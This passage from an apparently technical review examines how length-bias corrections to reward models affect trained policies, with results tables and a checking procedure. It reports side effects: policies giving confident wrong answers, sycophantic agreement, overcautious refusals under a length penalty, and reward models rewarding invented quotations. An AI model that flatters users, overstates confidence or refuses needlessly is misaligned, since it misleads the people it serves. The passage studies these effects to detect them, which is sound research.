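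| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the stated confidence was useless for telling them apart.

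At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than without a penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy had fallen by 15 points while the policy's stated confidence in its answers had risen slightly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. Accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a penalty, so ordinary reward training didn't cause the drop.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as bias substitution, with confidence replacing length. A plausible mechanism is that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score answers higher without them. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. All five of their reward models, including the Skywork model used here, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.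 When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%.

However, losing hedges would make answers sound more confident without making them wrong. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The loss of hedges therefore accounts for the smaller part of the widening. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test directly whether the reward model rewarded confidence more by the end. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy too.

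The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, against 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The penalty probably lowers accuracy, by anywhere from a few points to more than twenty.

The strong penalty was also more than this reward model needed. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length, and training without a penalty had added just 12 tokens. At λ = 4, the average length was back near the starting model's, and the drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that the usual checks miss. It is weaker evidence about a moderate correction to a reward model with a strong length bias, and it covers only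 one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues mention a related result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of penalty with three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models and a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare them with refusals from a policy trained without the penalty, so the evidence is only suggestive.

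### Testing two published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc calibration and the removal of a length direction on the five reward models from the measurement section. Calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. The within-prompt correlations tell a different story:

| Reward model | Original | Calibrated | Length direction removed |
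|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for shorter or longer answers. Most of the pooled correlation with length had come from differences between prompts, so a calibration curve steep enough to remove it overcorrected for length among answers to a single prompt.

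On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the error went in the opposite direction. The newer models' within-prompt correlations had been close to zero, and calibration raised them to between 0.07 and 0.15. Subtracting the fitted curve favors longer solutions where the curve falls with length, so it must mostly have fallen on these problems, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions and earn lower rewards.

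The next table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for answers selected by each corrected reward against those selected by the original reward. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Calibrated | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
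| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made the selected answers significantly worse for two models. It also lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction improved the AlpacaEval answers for four models. On GSM8K, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and hardly changed the other models' accuracy.

The results in the two tables don't match well, though. Removing the length direction brought the Allen Institute model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero, yet its answers worsened more than any other model's. Its original penalty on longer answers may have been partly justified. Calibration pushed the smallest Skywork model furthest toward short answers, but its win rate still rose slightly. So although the within-prompt correlation is a better check than the pooled one, it doesn't reliably predict whether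 answers will improve.

Fein and Lamparth worked on both the re-test and the method that did better in it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. They also ran calibration at its default strength, which is adjustable. The setting that worked best for calibration's designers on RewardBench was about 1.4 times the default, which would have pushed the newer models even further toward short answers on AlpacaEval. A weaker setting might have done better.

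### Results from another group

Shinoda and colleagues, who have no connection to the Stanford group, compared calibration and a plain length penalty as two baselines for their own method. They reported accuracy on RewardBench separately for pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. They also used RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more attractive style in the Easy part and the worse answer has it in the Hard part.

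| Reward model | RewardBench, longer preferred | RewardBench, shorter preferred | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
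| GRM, calibrated | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

For FsfairX, calibration looks like a clear success on RewardBench, where it gains 8 points on one kind of pair and loses less than 2 on the other. On RM-Bench, it turns a 39-point advantage for attractive answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones. Overall accuracy there is 71.3% both before and after calibration, so the change isn't visible in that figure. For GRM, calibration changes almost nothing on RewardBench but brings accuracy on the two parts of RM-Bench close to equal. A developer can't assume that a correction that works on one dataset will work on another.

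Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected rewards to label training pairs for a Llama and a Gemma model. Two corrections, two reward models and two trained models gave eight comparisons with uncorrected rewards. The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight, and the raw win rate fell in seven. The largest change came with a length penalty on GRM, which raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, lowered its raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, and made its answers 28% shorter.

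Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections penalised long answers more than necessary. They may be right, but the raw win rate should fall somewhat even after a perfect correction, because it includes the judge's bias towards long answers. The controlled win rate, by contrast, can remove credit for useful detail. Scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell slightly in six of the eight comparisons. None of these measures can show whether the shorter answers were better, because each relies on a judge whose ratings may depend on length.

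### Checking the other named attributes

The formula from the proof implies that removing length from a reward tends to change every attribute that correlates with length in the starting model's answers. Among the HelpSteer attributes, complexity will probably drop. Correctness may drop too, because it includes coverage, so it helps to score accuracy and coverage separately.

Shorter answers usually have fewer lists and headers, so when measuring formatting, bullet points per hundred words are more informative than a simple count. Stated confidence needs a separate test because it isn't among HelpSteer's attributes and none of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had measured it in a trained policy. Twelve of those works reported better policies but not enough about other features to rule out a side effect.

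A length penalty could also favour answers that flatter the user by agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person were 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The starting model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

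Someone has to choose which features to check and decide which are unwanted. If confidence weren't on the list, the training experiment would count as overcorrection instead of bias substitution, even with the same drop in accuracy. A good result also covers only the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), which tested the same Skywork reward model with length-matched rewrites. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model scored responses with the feature higher, but a language model judge rated them worse. These features included triple spaces between words and invented quotations, which few developers would think to look for.

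A longer list also produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change when none has. A small test can miss real changes, which makes the correction seem to have no side effects. Averages can also hide changes that cancel, such as more confidence on hard questions and less on easy ones.

If a language model scores the attributes, it should score each one in a separate request to limit the halo effect. It also shouldn't be the reward model used to train the policy, or use the same scoring instructions as that model, because it would then reward the same mistakes.

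### A procedure

The cheaper checks come first, so that a developer can abandon a bad correction before paying for policy training.

1. **Measure the within-prompt correlation.** Use several answers per prompt, on prompts that played no part in fitting the correction, and repeat this for each kind of task. A change of sign suggests that the correction is too strong. A value near zero is only a reason to continue.

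2. **Compare accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter and when it is longer.** A good correction raises the first figure without lowering the second by much. If the two changes cancel, overall accuracy will hide them. Pairs in which someone has checked the facts are best, since ordinary preference labels may contain the length bias that the developer is trying to remove.

3. **Look at answers selected or trained with the corrected reward.** Best-of-n selection is the cheaper option, with the original and corrected rewards choosing from the same candidates. A developer who plans to train a policy should also do a short training run with each reward, using several seeds and the same β, and compare the spread of the two sets of rewards.

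4. **Check the other attributes in those answers.** The list should exist before anyone sees the results, and should include complexity, coherence, formatting, confidence, flattery and refusals. Reading a few dozen answers may turn up something that the list missed.

5. **Test correctness on questions with known answers.** At least some should require the policy to produce an answer itself, because multiple-choice accuracy barely moved in the experiment where TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. If correctness drops, repeat the test with a weaker correction.

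6. **Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a second starting model, preferably from a different family.** The effect of a correction depends on which features go together in the starting model's answers. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, the same length penalty on GRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points for Llama but only 2.8 for Gemma, while both lost about 7 points of raw win rate.
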